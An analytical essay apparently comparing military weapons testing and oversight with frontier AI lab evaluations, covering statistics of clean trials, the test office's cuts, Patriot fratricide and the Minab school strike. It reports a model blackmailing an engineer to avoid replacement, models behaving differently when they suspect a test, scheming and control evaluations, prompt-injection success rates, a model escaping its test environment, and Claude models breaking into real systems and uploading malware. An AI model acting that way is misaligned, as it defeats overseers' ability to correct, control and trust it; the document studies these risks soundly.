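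The labs' frameworks mostly sort whole models by capability, so they don't produce a comparable list of hazards with a named person accepting each one. But the military grid depends on engineers' estimates, and a programme manager who wants to avoid asking a superior to accept a risk has a reason to prefer a rating of "remote" to "occasional".

Likelihood is particularly hard to estimate for software, so the standard combines severity with the amount of control the software has. If software controls hardware that could kill people, and nobody can step in, engineers must analyse its requirements, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they don't finish this work, the programme must record the risk as high. Neural networks fit this method badly because their behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, image-recognition models can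 have up to hundreds of millions of these numbers, most with no straightforward meaning that an engineer could check.

### What labs measure

The drone's testers mainly check whether it can do its job. Labs test their models for that too, but their safety evaluations largely check whether a model can do things it shouldn't.

In dangerous-capability tests, staff look for abilities that might take a model past a capability threshold. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire biological weapons. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored an average of 25%, and those who could also use the model with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. Anthropic gave both figures a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and the two ranges don't overlap. This result was part of the evidence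 for giving the model stronger safeguards.

The trial is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. CSIS wants the Pentagon to run such studies on military tasks. They would show whether a planning tool helps officers, which a model's score alone can't.

Labs also test their safeguards through red-teaming, in which people or software try to get around them. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred, so the single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

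In one test from the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4, the model worked as an assistant at an imaginary company. It read emails saying a new model was about to replace it, and others revealing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often it would blackmail a real customer. The test does show that the model was capable of blackmail, which ordinary tests of helpfulness would probably have missed.

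Frontier models have become far more capable since then, but labs still rely on these kinds of evaluation. None of them is equivalent to the operational test, which needs a stated mission.

### How much twenty clean firings prove

Suppose the army fires 20 loitering munitions and none of them attacks the wrong vehicle. This sounds reassuring, but it proves surprisingly little.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate such a clean run would be quite unlikely. The answer is:

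p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 firings, this comes to 13.9%, so the army can be 95% confident only that the munition fails less than about one time in seven. To show that it fails less than one time in 1,000, the army would need 2,995 firings without a failure. If one firing failed, the army would need roughly 4,700 in total.

Some industries set standards that depend on figures like these. In Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the examples include safety integrity levels, which rate how reliably a safety system works when people need it. The formula gives the number of clean trials it would take to show that a system had reached each level:

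| Safety integrity level | Highest allowed failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Twenty firings without an accident wouldn't be enough to show that an accident is "improbable," the lowest probability level in MIL-STD-882E. Showing that by trials alone would take about three million firings. Nobody tests missiles that many times, so engineers also rely on analysis, backup systems and physical limits, such as a fuel tank too small for a drone to reach a town. The manual also encourages simulation, particularly for rare and dangerous conditions, but testers then have to show that the simulator resembles the real world.

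Labs can run large numbers of tests more easily than militaries can, because software can put 3,000 questions to a language model very quickly. But labs need much lower failure rates. If customers sent a model a billion requests a day and it failed dangerously on one in a million, it would fail dangerously 1,000 times a day.

### Enemies, new conditions and models that notice the test

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. War breaks both assumptions. If an enemy discovers a paint pattern that hides tanks from the recogniser, it can paint all its tanks. Every drone with the same software will then miss them, so the failure rate could jump from nearly zero to nearly 100% overnight.

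The prompt injection results also show that the attempts weren't independent. If each attempt had a separate 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99%. The real figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some attacks evidently had much better chances than others, so an attacker who had failed repeatedly was less likely to succeed on the next attempt. Assuming independence overstated the risk here, but it would greatly understate the risk once an attacker had found a method that worked and shared it with everyone else.

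Changed conditions cause problems even without an enemy. Firing a munition 20 times on a dry range in July tests it in only one kind of weather. The dogfighting AI had performed well in a simulator many times before it was used with a real aircraft and a nervous pilot.

A language model, unlike a missile, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditing tool. It may have suspected a test in other conversations without mentioning it. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests in a similar way, but engineers had deliberately programmed them to run cleaner in the laboratory.

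If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, 3,000 clean runs will measure its behavior in tests precisely but won't show how it behaves in use. A withheld test set doesn't solve this problem either, because a question the model has never seen can still look like a test question.

Military testers could borrow from the labs. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon test models for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them. Apollo specialises in such tests, so it has an interest in the recommendation. Testers would check whether a model lies, disables its oversight or deliberately underperforms. They would start in a controlled setting, then move to realistic ones, beginning with low stakes and unclassified information. The Pentagon would decide beforehand what results it expected. Until new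 guidance was ready, it would write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes.

Apollo acknowledges that finding no scheming doesn't prove there is none, so it also recommends control evaluations, in which testers assume that a scheming model has gone undetected and check whether other safeguards would contain the harm. These evaluations depend less on detecting scheming, because a safeguard such as a lock on a weapons network should work whether or not the model is scheming.

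### The argument over "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to bringing lab methods into military work. They accuse the labs of keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with weaker ones, a practice they call "safety revisionism".

Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate the risks of a technology, but that in a democracy they shouldn't decide how much risk the public has to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once society has settled on such a limit, engineers can try to show that a particular plant stays below it.

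Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both setting the safety thresholds, often without numbers, and judging whether their own models meet them. The term "safety case" traditionally refers to an assessment of a specific system against an existing limit, but Google DeepMind's framework used it for something that helps set the limit.

Like Callahan, they think military tests have to fit a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and would not accept a good score on general vehicle tests instead. Similarly, a model's results on puzzles or biology questions can't show that it is fit to help choose targets. But officials who see familiar terms such as "safety case" may assume that the model has met the usual military standard. Khlaaf made a similar criticism of the Pentagon's contracts with four frontier AI companies. According to the AI Now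 Institute, she said that, judging by public evaluation results, the companies' models would probably miss the usual defence thresholds for critical military work.

They are right that labs shouldn't get to choose society's tolerance for risk, but their argument makes the established military thresholds sound more solid than they are. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the test manual sets a limit on how many mistakes an autonomous weapon may make. MIL-STD-882E gives figures, but acquisition officials accept the risks, and the public seldom has any say. The manual gives no procedure for generative AI, so the military doesn't yet have a complete method there for the labs to weaken.

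The labs' defenders can also reply that capability tests address a danger that traditional safety engineering largely leaves out. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a weapon has not malfunctioned. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse of technology is an old problem and that many of the feared abilities are speculative. That second claim was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, after an OpenAI research model broke out of its test environment and Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

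Apollo's proposal suggests a way to reconcile the two sides, because it adds lab tests to the military process without removing anything. The real danger is in replacing military tests with lab tests. An officer who wants help with a strike plan needs to know how often the model misreads a map or overlooks a school, which a biological weapons score doesn't measure. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the Pentagon test models on tasks like these before it awards a contract, repeat the tests after deployment, and design and run them itself instead of letting vendors lead.

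## Who checks the testers, and who can bypass them

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after the armed services had repeatedly missed serious faults in their own weapons. M16 rifles had jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. A Marine quoted in POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* said that counts after firefights found that up to half of the rifles had failed. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that campaigns for a stronger test office. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5, according to a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

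A service that has spent years on a weapon usually wants it to pass its tests, and so do the officers whose careers depend on it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, struggled for years to get the Army to fire live anti-tank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition. In 1986 Congress made live-fire testing part of the office's job.

### What the law blocks

A section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, protects the office's independence. The president appoints the director from civilian life, without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the director can take a concern directly to the defense secretary without anyone's permission. The president can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

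Another section of the U.S. Code ties the office's work to production. If the tank-hunting drone were a major programme, it would work like this:

1. The director approves the Army's test plan in writing, including its funding. Operational testing can't begin before that.
2. The director decides how many drones the Army buys for the test. This matters a great deal, since 20 clean firings prove so little.
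3. The Army runs the test. The manufacturer's employees can't take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A simulation alone doesn't count.
4. The director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the drone is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees in Congress get exactly the same report as the secretary, who can attach comments but can't edit it.
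5. The Pentagon may then decide whether to go beyond low-rate initial production, the limited early batches that come before full-rate production.

The law therefore requires a report before the Pentagon starts full-rate production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. If the director found the drone unsuitable for combat, the secretary could still order thousands once the committees had received the report. As POGO points out, the secretary and Congress can both go ahead when a report describes serious deficiencies, as they did with the F-35 fighter jet. An unfavourable report gives Congress a reason to refuse the money and makes it hard for the secretary to claim ignorance later.

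The Army can also build many drones before the director reports, because low-rate production often covers about 10% of the planned purchase. An army that wanted 30,000 drones could build roughly 3,000 first, and could even use them in a war. In that case, the law requires the director to report "as soon as practicable" after the Pentagon decides to put the weapon into operational use early. So the statute limits how many drones the Army builds more than it controls when the Army first uses them. Senior review does come before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive it.

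Many AI projects are also too cheap to qualify automatically. The office must cover programmes with more than $525 million in research and development costs (in 2020 dollars) or more than $3 billion in expected procurement costs, according to *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025). A small drone might cost far less, and a software update almost certainly would. The director can bring a cheaper programme under the same rules by designating it as a major one, but doesn't have to, and a director with few staff has a reason not to.

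### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shed all its "non-statutory or redundant functions". The memo containing the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Everyone else was to receive notice within seven days. Hegseth put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support and named Carroll Quade, who had been in charge of Navy testing, as acting head. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

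A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office had gone from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. It had filled 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so it lost somewhat fewer people than posts. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, but unevenly. According to GAO, the group that covers land weapons, which would presumably oversee the imaginary drone, went from 19 posts to 4 and had recovered only to 5.

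The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes each year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office decided that the rest no longer needed its oversight.

The XM7, the Army's new rifle and intended successor to the M16 family, was one of the weapons that lost operational test oversight. The office's latest annual report had found that the rifle, with its computerised sight, had a low probability of completing one 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The office kept oversight of the rifle's live-fire testing, but those tests measure lethality. POGO argues that only an operational test would show whether a squad fights better with the XM7 when each soldier carries 140 rounds instead of 210.

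The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and GAO didn't identify a faulty weapon that testing had missed. Still, a weakened test office is less likely to find such a weapon, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

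### The Pentagon's case for a smaller office

The Pentagon said the cuts would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. This argument has some merit. The services have their own operational test agencies, so the office spends much of its time checking work other government employees have already done. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

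Hegseth also argues more broadly for speed. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times (2026), he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed projects so that troops don't have to fight with outdated equipment. That trade is reasonable when the failure is a cancelled contract, but worse when it is a target recogniser that confuses harvesters with tanks, because skipping the test moves the risk from the buyers to soldiers and civilians.

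Independent checks are also meant to duplicate some work, as when an auditor goes over accounts that a company's bookkeepers have already added up. The Pentagon could have answered this objection by showing which of the office's functions were true duplicates. Hegseth's memo cites an internal study, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote in their August letter that Congress had not received any analysis to justify the cuts. The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its work.

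Anonymous sources gave Albon another explanation. They described long-standing friction between the office and the services, and said the final trigger was the office's decision to put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned $175 billion missile defence system, on its oversight list. If they are right, the office lost most of its staff partly because it tried to do its job. The claim is far from proven because it rests on unnamed people with their own loyalties, but the timing is consistent with it.

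By the end of July 2026, the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The passage of law that Warren and Norcross quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of a restricted report but doesn't mention a website, so the Pentagon may technically be complying. For decades outsiders could read these reports and learn, for instance, that a new rifle was unreliable, but now they depend on someone in Congress to pass the information on.

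### The rapid route around the office

The services can also buy weapons through a faster process called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the traditional steps. As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. Military Times reported that Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

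The office's staff told GAO they worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The statutes don't name middle-tier programmes, so the director has to decide to add each one. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of oversight for them.

A service may well have a legitimate reason to use the fast route. A process designed for aircraft carriers makes little sense for a drone whose software will be out of date in two years. The service can still test a middle-tier weapon, and the Pentagon's own policies still apply. But the weapon may avoid oversight by a director who can reject the test plan and report the results to Congress. Autonomous weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly are obvious candidates for this route, so the strongest legal check on testing may not apply to them.

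### The Barrier Removal Board

In a memo setting out a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo doesn't define alignment, which could mean either that AI systems pursue the intended aims or just that offices agree with each other. Either way, Hegseth was telling his staff to favor speed over caution before they had looked at any particular system.

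The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and rules on sharing data. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can send obstacles it can't remove higher up for an immediate decision. In a speech about the strategy, Hegseth said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

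The limit to statutes protects the operational test office's powers over major programmes, along with the law on live-fire testing. It does not protect most of the rules that deal specifically with AI, because the Pentagon wrote those itself:

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The director's report before full-rate production of a major programme | Statute | No |
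| Live-fire testing of major weapons and munitions | Statute | No |
| A test set that the AI's developers never see | Manual 5000.101 | Yes, on the memo's wording |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, since the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary |

The answers in the table are based on the memo's wording, and the board may be more restrained in practice. No waivers by the board are publicly known, but the public might never find out if it did waive a test. Congress must be notified when the deputy secretary waives senior review, but this requirement doesn't cover waivers of the test manual.

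The under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer, runs the board and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), another memo issued that day put this official in charge of a group of organisations that includes the AI office and the centre that manages test resources. One person is therefore responsible for getting AI into use quickly, judging whether some of it is safe enough to develop, and deciding which rules to waive. A lab's chief executive is in much the same position.

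The memo also sets a target of deploying the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". Testers can learn a lot in 30 days, especially if the lab provides the model early, but the Pentagon still has no agreed procedure for testing generative AI. A study with enough officers to show clearly whether a model improves their planning could easily take longer than a month.

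The reporting rules also give officials a reason not to delay deployment. They have to report monthly on how fast the leading projects are deploying AI, and the department will decide future funding mainly by how much people use each system and how much it helps the mission. The public text contains no equivalent measure of failures or near misses, so an official who delays a model to investigate a strange result will look worse in the monthly figures than one who never investigates.

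Holland & Knight expects the board to shorten the time for testing. It also expects tension between AI companies' usual safety restrictions and the memo's requirement that contracts permit "any lawful use". The firm thinks the Pentagon will probably stay strict about cybersecurity. That would make sense, since a stolen or hacked model harms the department itself, and even people who want to move fast would want to avoid that.

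### What outside evaluators of labs may see

Frontier labs have no counterpart to the operational test office. Their outside evaluators mostly work by agreement with the lab, which can usually decide how much to show them and for how long.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, is the best known private evaluator. In early 2025, it had about a week to test a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before release, and about three weeks to test o3. METR warned that its results from these short tests were preliminary. Hurried testing tends to underestimate what a model can do, because the model may do much better once someone has built the right tools around it.

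METR had more access to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report. By contrast, Congress must receive the operational test director's report exactly as the secretary received it.

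A company has legitimate secrets and would show very little to an evaluator who couldn't promise to keep them. The Pentagon's testers are government employees with security clearances, so they can read secret material and report on it to other cleared people, while a private evaluator such as METR has no such audience. If METR found something alarming in confidential material and the lab refused to let it publish, there might be nobody it could lawfully tell.

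Anthropic tried a different arrangement later in 2025. It gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and METR published its own review. METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the argument. This kind of review covers the lab's reasoning as well as the model's scores. It also lets an outsider tell readers whether the passages the lab blacked out would change their conclusions.

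Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, describes itself as a source of additional checks, not a regulator. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the national standards agency. In August 2024, the center signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, but no power over the release.

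The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. Both routinely got around the safeguards they tested, and they noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. Anthropic released the model. This may have been sensible, because the model was much less capable than today's and its rivals were no better protected. But it shows that a bad result obliged the company to do little. A Pentagon programme can also go ahead after an unfavourable report, but the defence committees must receive the report first.

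The newest arrangements go further, though neither gives outsiders a veto. In OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments, testers may notice things they would not have thought to ask about from outside the company. Anthropic's trust can demand an outside review of a risk report even if executives don't want one. This makes Anthropic's rule the more robust of the two, but it still depends on a policy the company can rewrite.

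### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend heavily on people inside the lab, who know which tests went badly and which questions are worth asking. A dispute at OpenAI showed how fragile this link can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides.

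OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

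Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. The two accounts may even be compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and a company could enforce that rule sincerely without noticing, or minding, that this leaves evaluators less informed. If other employees can't tell in advance which conversations are allowed, many will say less to be safe, even if OpenAI never intended that.

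Military law gives the director a stronger right to test results than METR has. The services must promptly report the results of all their operational tests to the director, who can send observers and has a right to records and data, according to a summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. An Army engineer who sends the director a bad result is therefore carrying out a legal duty, while a lab employee needs the company's permission to send one to METR. In practice, however, the director's staff lost access to test data for two months when a contract ended.

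### Which checkers the checked can remove

The operational test office is better protected than any outside evaluator of a lab, but the protection covers less than one might expect:

| Checker | What the institution it checks can do to it | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | The secretary can cut its staff and contractors, but can't remove the director or abolish the office | Operational tests with an inadequate plan, and full-rate production of a major programme until it has reported |
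| GAO | The Pentagon can be slow to answer, but GAO works for Congress | Nothing |
| METR and other private evaluators | The lab can end their access or restrict what they publish | Nothing |
| British and American government institutes | The lab can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, but can't close the institute | Nothing, under those agreements |
| A lab's own safety staff | The lab can dismiss them | Whatever the lab's framework allows, unless top leadership overrules them |

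The office is independent of the services and the officials who buy weapons, but not of the administration as a whole. The president appoints both the secretary and the director and can remove either. To shrink the office, Hegseth only had to decide that 30 civilians could do the work the statutes required. He didn't need to dismiss a Senate-confirmed official or persuade Congress to change the law.

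A lab could get rid of an outside evaluator even more easily, by not inviting it back. The lab might get bad publicity, particularly if it had worked with METR on every previous model. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, and that pressure is much harder for outsiders to see than a cut in staff. METR has tried to reduce the pressure by not accepting payment from labs for its evaluations, although it still needs access to their models.

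Congress has at least been able to respond to the cuts at the test office. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. BillSponsor's list of contents for the House's fiscal year 2027 draft includes a section on the office's deputy directors. Hegseth had abolished the senior civilian rank for those posts, which had put the deputies on a level with two-star generals in arguments with the services. The House passed its draft by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (POGO, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

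## Failures after deployment and how each institution responds

Even a fully staffed test office misses some faults, so both institutions also need a way to handle failures in use. Somebody has to notice the failure and reach a person with the authority to stop the system. Investigators may or may not publish what went wrong, and the consequences may fall on people other than those who made the mistake. The armed forces have been dealing with such failures for much longer than the labs. One of their best-documented cases involves Patriot, the Army's air-defence system.

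### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Soon afterwards, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

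The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado in May 2004. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight, using criteria broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew couldn't easily check with anyone else because the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

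A rule that a person must approve every attack would not have saved the Tornado, because people approved the attack on it with almost no information besides the computer's incorrect output.

The F/A-18 shoot-down happened differently. After the first shoot-down, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Paul Scharre recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a unit then saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. There was no missile, and interference between nearby radars may have created the false signal. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

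In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. Counting the F-16, the units had wrongly treated three friendly aircraft as threats, or about one for every 13,700 sorties. Yet a quarter of the known targets were friendly, because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. The loitering munition does badly over a busy road for the same reason.

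Designers built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow operator is a serious danger. The task force found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Training and testing had given too little weight to situations with many friendly aircraft and very few missiles.

Some of the faults were already known, though. The task force said the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the shoot-downs, has written that testers had also seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war. According to him, the Army had not properly dealt with the problem. So better tests alone might not have prevented the deaths.

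The task force recommended better identification equipment, a shared picture of the airspace and more control for operators, which would require new software, displays and training. In 2017 Hawley still argued that the Army had put more effort into technical fixes than into training crews to tell when the computer was wrong.

Commanders reacted to the first shoot-down within days, but another pilot died ten days after it. Both governments published explanations within two years, in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. As far as the public record shows, nobody who designed, tested or operated the system was punished.

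### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war with Iran hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Missiles struck the building, which had stood there for years, on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed and identified 123 of them as children, all aged 13 or younger.

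The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. But an initial military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Reuters first reported that finding on 5 March, five days after the strike.

The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed new public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

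The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. That finding never properly reached the people who prepared the targets. CNN reported that senior commanders had also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

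The rush is a poor excuse for overlooking a fixed building, because the military could have checked its targets long before the war. If analysts had spent 20 minutes looking at recent images of each target in the roughly 1,000 attacks reported for the first day, the work would have taken about 333 hours, or one working day for 42 people. A full target review takes longer, but the sports field alone should have led someone to question the target.

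The Pentagon had also cut some of the staff whose work might have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former official at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts there ended work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Bryant, a critic of the cuts, said it was well known that the lists were out of date. Even if the work had continued, an update might not have covered this school in time.

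### What is known about AI's role

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school, but the Pentagon did use AI in the campaign, including the Maven Smart System. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House figure quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Critics argued that overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors and civilian deaths.

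The available accounts attribute the failure at Minab mostly to people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades and that military lawyers check. People would also have reviewed the targets in the day or two before the attack. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people, likewise reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error.

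That doesn't rule out AI, which could have passed on the old label or helped planners move so quickly that reviewers had less time for each target. Amnesty International USA complained in June that there was still no further information on whether AI had played any part. It noted that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he didn't know if or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran. If the lab doesn't know whether its model was involved, it can't learn much from the failure.

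In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the military responsible in any case. She compares Minab with American strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in Kabul in 2021. She is right that armies made this kind of mistake long before they had language models. But a system that produces targets faster can also spread an old mistake faster, and the person who signs off may not catch it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

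### Nine months without a published report

Outsiders learned about the strike on the day it happened and soon found evidence of who was responsible. ProPublica reported that by 8 March the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile hitting the area next to the school. The Associated Press was told that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit, although it took time to confirm that the building was a school.

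The official explanation has been much slower:

- In March, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* later relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had started late.
- In May, the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base.
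- In late June, President Trump said "I don't think it was us", while Hegseth promised to release the report when the time was right. Investigators had done much of their work by then, and Central Command was reviewing the findings.
- In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list for years.
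- In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to hold the report back until after the November elections.

No report appeared before the elections. Press TV's *Minab schoolchildren victims of 'two dirty bombs'* (2026) reported on 26 November that Washington had still published no results. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a vested interest in the subject, but no American publication of the findings is known.

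The Pentagon can work faster than this. In 2021 it took less than a month to accept responsibility for the strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and give details, though it punished nobody. It took about seven months to publish its report on the 2015 attack on the Afghan hospital, after which it disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. No punishments over Minab are publicly known, and so far the families of the dead have suffered nearly all the consequences.

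### Lab models that entered real systems

The labs' most serious known failures of 2026 happened during training and testing rather than during customer use. A closer military comparison would be a prototype missile that flies off the test range and lands on someone's property.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributed the incidents partly to the models themselves. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks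 recklessly.

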